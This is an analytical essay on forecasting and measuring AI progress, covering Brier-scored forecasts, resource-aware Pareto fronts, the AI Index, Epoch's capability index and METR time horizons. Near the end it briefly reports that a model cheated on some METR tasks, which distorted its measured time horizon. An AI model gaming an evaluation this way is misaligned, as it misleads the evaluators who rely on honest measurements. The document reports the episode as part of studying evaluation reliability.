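All four errors were overestimates of progress. Brundage pointed out that some of his forecasts had no upper limit and so could only fail in that direction, but he didn't think this fully excused the errors. He had deferred to a few optimistic experts in his forecasts for speech and Montezuma's Revenge. He had also taken the excitement around transfer learning as a sign that results were near, but researchers may flock to a problem because it is difficult. The lesson he stressed was that the forecasts that extended a numerical trend did best.

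A forecast can be too early and still be right about the direction of progress. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge. The machine learning researchers Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2016 had been more cautious. Their median answers gave such a result a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. This is only weak evidence that their forecasts were too cautious, because only about 20 people answered each version of the question and events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

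### Scoring the forecasts

Brundage graded himself with the Brier score,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. He published a score of 0.22 and called it barely better than chance.

Brundage's published sum contains a small error. It includes, as a twelfth term, a side forecast about which techniques would help with transfer learning. He had said he would leave this forecast out because it only applied if his main forecast on transfer learning came true. The table recalculates the sum without it. The last column marks the three Atari score forecasts as false, as they would be under Bellemare's equal-compute standard.

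| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| A3C's Atari score with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Superhuman scores on Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 | 0.16 |
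| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo at Go | 90% | True | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Superhuman score on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | 60% | False | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | 2.3225 | 3.3225 |
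| Brier score (total ÷ 11) | | | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The slip worsened his score by about 0.01, while applying the compute condition takes it from slightly better than always saying 50% to clearly worse. I wouldn't judge his skill by the 0.30, because he would presumably have chosen other probabilities if the question had fixed the amount of compute.

The lesson about trends is less certain. The three forecasts Brundage made by extending a graph have an average squared error of 0.12, against 0.25 for the other eight, but the error for those three rises to 0.45 when results are compared at equal compute. Extending trends worked better for predicting what laboratories would publish than for predicting how good the algorithms would get.

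Eleven forecasts is also a small sample, and Ape-X alone settled two of them. Brundage called the forecast about human-level AI a freebie, and the one about AlphaGo seemed like a freebie in retrospect. Without those two forecasts, the score is 0.26. He added that it was hard to say what a good score would be because nobody knew how predictable AI progress was.

Brundage has since made a much bolder forecast. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Brundage and Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, sets out a bet they agreed in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. In September 2026, Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) put the number solved at "approximately zero", but he is a party to the bet, the judges have yet to decide,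 and his count predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. His *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) stresses how much human guidance that proof took, which matters because the bet asks for scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement.

### Counting the costs

Bellemare's caveat is one case of a wider problem that Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, including Brundage and Hernández-Orallo, set out to treat formally in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018). They argue that researchers work on what the field measures, so a field that measures only performance will get too little work on achieving the same performance with less data or fewer other resources, or across more problems.

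Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list eight resources that an AI system may use: data, knowledge, software, hardware, manipulation, computation, network facilities and time. "Knowledge" covers the rules and features that experts build in, and "manipulation" is mostly human help, such as teaching a robot. The boundaries are fuzzy, since labelled examples are data but also the product of human work. The researchers accept this as long as every resource is counted somewhere, which guards against omissions but not double counting.

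For a user with consistent preferences, a utility function can combine performance ψ and the eight resources r into one number:

U(ψ, r) = U(ψ, r₁, r₂, …, r₈)

In simple cases this is the benefit of the performance minus the cost of each resource:

U(ψ, r) = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

Which of two programs is better can depend on how much the buyer values accuracy. Suppose one translation program gets 92% of sentences right and costs $900 a month, and another gets 88% right and costs $100. A hospital that values each percentage point at $300 a month gets a net benefit of $26,700 from the first program and $26,300 from the second, so it should buy the first. A student who values each point at $10 a month gets $20 from the first and $780 from the second, and should buy the cheaper one.

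Costs also arise at different times. Developers pay a system cost once, to invent and build the thing, and then there is an application cost for each new user or use:

total cost = C + Σ Cⱼ

where C is the system cost, Cⱼ is the cost of application j, and the sum runs over all n applications. Early speech recognisers needed hours of adjustment for each user, and later ones didn't. To put invented numbers on it, a recogniser that costs $1 million to build and $50 per user is cheaper for 10,000 users than one that costs $3 million and $1 per user. For a million users it costs $51 million, against $4 million. This is the paper's economic case for generality: it is worth paying more up front for a system that adapts easily, if enough people will use it.

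Some of the burdens fall on people who never agreed to them. When companies saved on wages by replacing call-centre staff with phone menus and voice recognition, their customers lost time and got frustrated. A speech recognition benchmark would measure the improvement in the technology but not these effects on customers.

### The Pareto front

Users have different utility functions, which are often unknown, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues fall back on the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without being worse on another. Ape-X scores higher than Rainbow but needs more compute, so neither removes the other from the front. Anyone forecasting "the best score" therefore has to specify how much compute is allowed.

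The shape of the front depends on whether mixing two systems gives a compromise between them. If system A scores 100 at a cost of 1 and system B scores 200 at a cost of 10, someone who owns both and picks one at random for each match scores 150 on average at a total cost of 11. This is worse than using B alone, so the front has steps. On the Atari games, however, one could train A on half the games and B on the other half, for an average score of 150 at an average cost of 5.5, so the front has straight slopes.

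Extending the front counts as progress, as long as somebody wants a system in that region. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also credit some methods that fall slightly short of the front, either because they let users trade one resource for another more easily or because they differ enough from the dominant approach to be worth keeping in case it stalls. These exceptions are sensible, but they require judgement, which the front was supposed to make less necessary.

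### Go and Atari

The first case study compares DeepMind's board-game programs on playing strength, computation and human manipulation. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues measured human manipulation by the strength of the players whose games a program learned from. To compare computation across chips, they treated one second-generation TPU (Google's AI chip) as equal to three first-generation TPUs, 36 graphics processors or 180 ordinary processors.

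AlphaGo Lee, which played Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, were on the front. AlphaGo Fan, which played Fan Hui, was not, because AlphaGo Zero played better with less computation and no human games. AlphaGo Lee's place seems uncertain, because AlphaGo Zero also beat it on strength and use of human games. AlphaGo Lee can only have stayed on the front by using less computation, and the paper's table marks its computation as only partly reported.

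AlphaZero was not on the front, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still call it a breakthrough because it could master chess and shogi as well as Go. One could object that a measure of progress misses something important if it leaves out a breakthrough. Their formula for total cost can account for generality, since a general program takes fewer resources to adapt to the next game, but the graph doesn't include the cost of adaptation.

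Adding generality as another dimension would put AlphaZero on the front, but as more dimensions are added, more systems tend to end up there. If 20 systems varied at random on nine unrelated measures, such as performance and the eight resources, the chance that one given system beats another on all nine would be 1 in 512, so on average fewer than one of the 20 would be off the front. With two measures, about 16 would be off the front. Real measures are related, so the problem is milder in practice, but a front that includes nearly every system is little help in measuring progress. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept that often no technique will be "better" than another, and leave the choice to the user.

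The second case study plots performance against computation for the Atari systems. The data came mostly from a collection by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, with Rainbow and a system called Reactor added. The front consisted of a method based on evolution strategies, versions of Reactor, and an early, simple method called Best Linear. Researchers had largely disregarded computation at first but had recently become more concerned with efficiency. Ape-X was not in the comparison, but it would probably have extended the front at the high-computation end without displacing the systems that used less.

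### Missing numbers

This approach is hard to apply because developers seldom report the resources they use. Of the 20 Atari entries, none reported hardware and only two fully reported software. Most gave partial information about computation, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimated it roughly from the type of method, the training set-up and comparisons in later papers. The board-game papers didn't report hardware either. The framework includes eight resources, but the researchers used only two for Go and one for Atari, and some of those values were guesses.

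Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge the gaps. They recommend that competitions reward more than performance, and suggest that reviewers and competition organisers could reward people who reduce the resources a system needs or make it easier to adapt. They also recommend that papers describe the whole range of results a method can reach as its resources vary. Many Atari papers already did a little of this with learning curves, which plot the score against the amount of play. These recommendations are reasonable for future work, but they can't recover the missing resource figures for old systems, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede that companies may have commercial reasons for secrecy.

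They argue that resource needs matter for security as well as efficiency. If a powerful capability needs very few resources, malicious people can obtain it too, and a graph of performance alone would not show this risk.

Organisers can get around some of the secrecy by running the tests themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% on a reasoning benchmark at a cost of $26,000. This single figure doesn't separate hardware from computation, and it presumably covers running the test but not training the model.

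## Later measures: many series or one number

Since 2015, most people tracking AI progress have either collected many separate series of results and left readers to draw conclusions, or compressed the results into a single number. The first approach looks closer to what Brundage asked for, but most work of this kind leaves out the part he cared about most, a model of why scores rise.

### Documented influence

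In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, an online notebook of AI results. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) list "Jack Clark and Miles Brundage's collection of AI progress measurements" among the eight sources that inspired the notebook or supplied data, and thank Brundage for his advice. This shows that they drew on the collection, but not that they drew on Brundage's model.

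The notebook has three levels. A problem is a type of task, such as reading comprehension. A metric is one way to test it, usually a dataset, and a measurement is the score of a particular program at a particular time. Eckersley and Nasser wanted each metric to specify what software could learn to do and from what training data. The training data mattered for the reading test bAbI, which programs had solved with 10,000 training examples per task but not with 1,000. The test therefore had two "states of the art" in Brundage's sense.

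In a list of questions and answers, Eckersley and Nasser say the notebook doesn't track the speed or efficiency of training, but that they would love it to. They also asked contributors to prioritize results near the best performance of the time, which would tend to leave out an efficient method that scored slightly lower. When Brundage and his co-authors used the notebook's results for their 2018 Atari comparison, they had to estimate the computation themselves.

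The EFF mainly wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start dealing with on legal, political and safety grounds. A list of solved and unsolved problems is enough for that, without any theory of causes. Nobody has updated the notebook since 2017.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) also cite Brundage's modelling paper in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They say they would welcome models with several inputs like the one he proposed, and call modelling AI progress an ambitious goal "that has seen few efforts".

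The survey behind their research agenda suggests why. They invited 32 specialists to propose questions and methods for the field. Fifteen took part, and twelve of them scored the proposals from 1 to 5. "How can we model AI progress?" got 3.76 for importance and 3.21 for feasibility, both slightly below the average for all questions. The choice between measuring tasks and measuring abilities got 2.38 for feasibility, the second-lowest score. Trend extrapolation got 4.4, well above the average for methods. Fewer than ten people scored most items, so small differences mean little, but extrapolation was clearly the easier option.

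Gruetzemacher and colleagues also proposed an experiment to forecast a benchmark score from the sizes of the largest model and the largest dataset. This would be about the simplest forecasting model that fits Brundage's description.

### The AI Index

The best-known collection of series is the AI Index, now at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Clark, who had compiled the progress data with Brundage, sat on its first steering committee. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the EFF supplied some of its data, so some of Brundage's numbers may have reached the index second-hand. Neither connection shows that his paper shaped the index's design.

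Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) has four main parts, plus a forum of expert comments. The first part covers the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and investment in startups. The second covers technical performance. The third, "derivative measures", relates the trends to one another, and the fourth compares machines with people.

The third part comes closest to Brundage's programme, because a causal model would have to start by relating trends. But its main product was the AI Vibrancy Index, which combines academic and industrial trends to measure how lively the field is. A field can be lively without AI systems improving much. The first report found that AI publishing had grown ninefold in twenty years and the number of active startups fourteenfold since 2000. These figures don't show how much the extra papers and companies improved AI performance.

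People at the index knew about the gap. In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) report on a 2019 workshop with more than 150 experts. One of its six main problems was what contributes to AI progress. They describe growing interest in how much data and compute an algorithm needs and how well it transfers to new domains, and they ask how to study the trade-offs between these properties and accuracy. This question is very close to the 2018 paper on neglected dimensions, though people worried about the cost of training could easily have reached it independently.

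The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters, on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Technical performance takes up 58 of the 384 pages before the appendix. In that chapter, Stanford HAI reports that AI agents still fail about one attempt in three and that robots struggle in unstructured environments, but that self-driving cars have reached mass deployment.

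This is useful for seeing where AI works and where it doesn't, but less useful for judging whether progress as a whole is speeding up, because failure rates and numbers of cars have no common unit.

### Putting the benchmarks on one scale

Long series are also hard to maintain. Researchers drop a test when it becomes too easy and move to a harder one, as Mishra and colleagues point out, so a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no test in common.

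Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this with a method similar to one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. They assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

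Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope α of 1. Model A was tested only on the easy one and scored 50%. Model C was tested only on the hard one and also scored 50%. Model B was tested on both, and scored 73% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. On the curve, a score of 50% puts a model level with a benchmark's difficulty, 73% puts it one unit above, and 12% puts it two units below. So B is one unit better than A, the hard benchmark is two units above B, and C is three units better than A, even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

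Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted them. The method uses no release dates or training compute, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

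The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continuously updated version that Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and gives every other model a 90% range relative to those two. Scores rise much faster with ECI on some benchmarks than on others. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

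### How much does one factor explain?

A composite index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI finds that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. Correlations are nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between benchmarks in the same subject.

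Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with spelling ability because both increase with age. Similarly, some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in a similar order. The correlation among models released in the same few months matters more to someone choosing between them, and Epoch AI expects the benchmarks to correlate less there.

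Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* measures the common factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all of the main benchmarks. That is a large share, but the analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, which could make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

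The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working through tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, which explains the title.

Ho and colleagues found the same specialisation in their formula's errors. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single capability number still explained 81% of the variation on average.

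Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. The mutualism model that Brundage borrows, in which abilities help one another grow, would be a third explanation.

Benchmark scores look much the same in all three cases, but forecasts would differ. If the contingent explanation is right, a cut in spending on one ability would let it fall behind, and the single number would become a worse summary. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for this explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding.

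This leaves open whether one number is enough to measure progress in Brundage's sense. The correlations are between different abilities, whereas many of his variables were resources. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out speed and price. Two systems could both score 150 on the ECI even if one cost a hundred times as much to run, and correlations between benchmarks would not reveal that difference in cost.

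### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is also a single number, but its unit is already familiar to people. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has about even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

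The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The horizon on these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. But the tasks all involved software engineering or research, and horizons in other domains can differ by orders of magnitude.

The error ranges are very wide. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to fail on the same tasks.

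METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a newer version with more tasks, but even this version is nearly too easy for the models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. For the strongest models, then, the time horizon is currently little more than a rough lower bound.

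### Are the steps equal?

The ECI and the time horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and they fitted the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data. This is good evidence that the composite measures something real, since METR measures it differently.

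It also shows the risk of reading too much into the shape of a graph. A year's progress adds 0.55 to the capability score, which multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Starting from ten minutes, the horizon would reach 76 minutes after one year and nearly ten hours after two. Progress in the two years would be equal on the capability scale, but the second year would add more than seven times as many hours to the horizon as the first.

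Neither description is wrong, because the data don't determine which increases in capability are equal. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the curve in the formula, which treats a move from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a move from 73% to 88%. Replacing every capability C with e^C, and rewriting the formula to match, would leave the predicted scores and the order of the models unchanged but turn the straight trend into an exponential one.

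A composite can show that one model is ahead of another and can help predict when models will reach a given score on a given benchmark, but it can't show that AI got "twice as capable". Claims that progress is accelerating are also weaker than they look, unless there is a reason to care about the particular scale used. There is more reason to care about hours of human work than about ECI points, because employers pay for hours, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

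The weights are also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though the questions hadn't changed. The problem isn't limited to this index. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise.

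### Ability profiles

A composite can also hide a model's weaknesses and strengths. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information about general capability, which tend to be the harder ones, so a model can rank very high and still fail at something easy. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain.

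An ability profile shows this unevenness because it scores each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and vision. The list comes from a theory of human intelligence that builds on John Carroll's work. Brundage's hierarchy of abilities also came from Carroll, so the shared source could explain the resemblance even if Brundage didn't influence the later paper.

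Hendrycks and colleagues then weight each ability at 10% and add the scores into a single number, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A system that also scored zero there but got full marks elsewhere would total 90%, although it might be useless for a job that requires learning from past mistakes.

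The AI capability indicators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also published in 2025, rate systems on nine scales, among them language, social interaction, creativity and manipulation of objects, without adding the scores together. Each scale has five levels, with descriptions of what a system at that level can do. In the first ratings, the systems of late 2024 were mostly at level 2 or 3. A government can compare these levels with the demands of an occupation. But five levels are coarse for a technology that changes every few months, and the step from 2 to 3 may be much bigger on one scale than on another.

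### Choosing a measure

For automation, a profile is usually better than a single number. Suppose a delivery job needs both language and manipulation, and one system scores 90 and 10 while another scores 50 and 50. Both average 50, but the first can't pick up the parcel. To use a profile, an employer also needs the system's price and speed, as in the 2018 utility function.

Critics of composites tend to overlook their use in studying causes, though. Estimating how inputs affect performance requires a measure that lasts longer than one benchmark. Ho and colleagues used their composite to compare models within families that developers had trained with the same methods, and estimated how much capability rose with compute alone. They credited the remaining growth at the frontier to better algorithms and data. The result depended heavily on the family. They estimated that efficiency was improving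 by a factor of four or five a year based on two generations of Meta's LLaMA models, but by a factor of twenty based on a third. This is a much smaller model than Brundage had in mind, but it connects an input to an outcome.

A composite may also give early warning if progress speeds up, for example because AI has begun to automate AI research. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. In the real data, they measured a rise in pace by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2. But their method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm is a reason to check the separate series to find out what changed.
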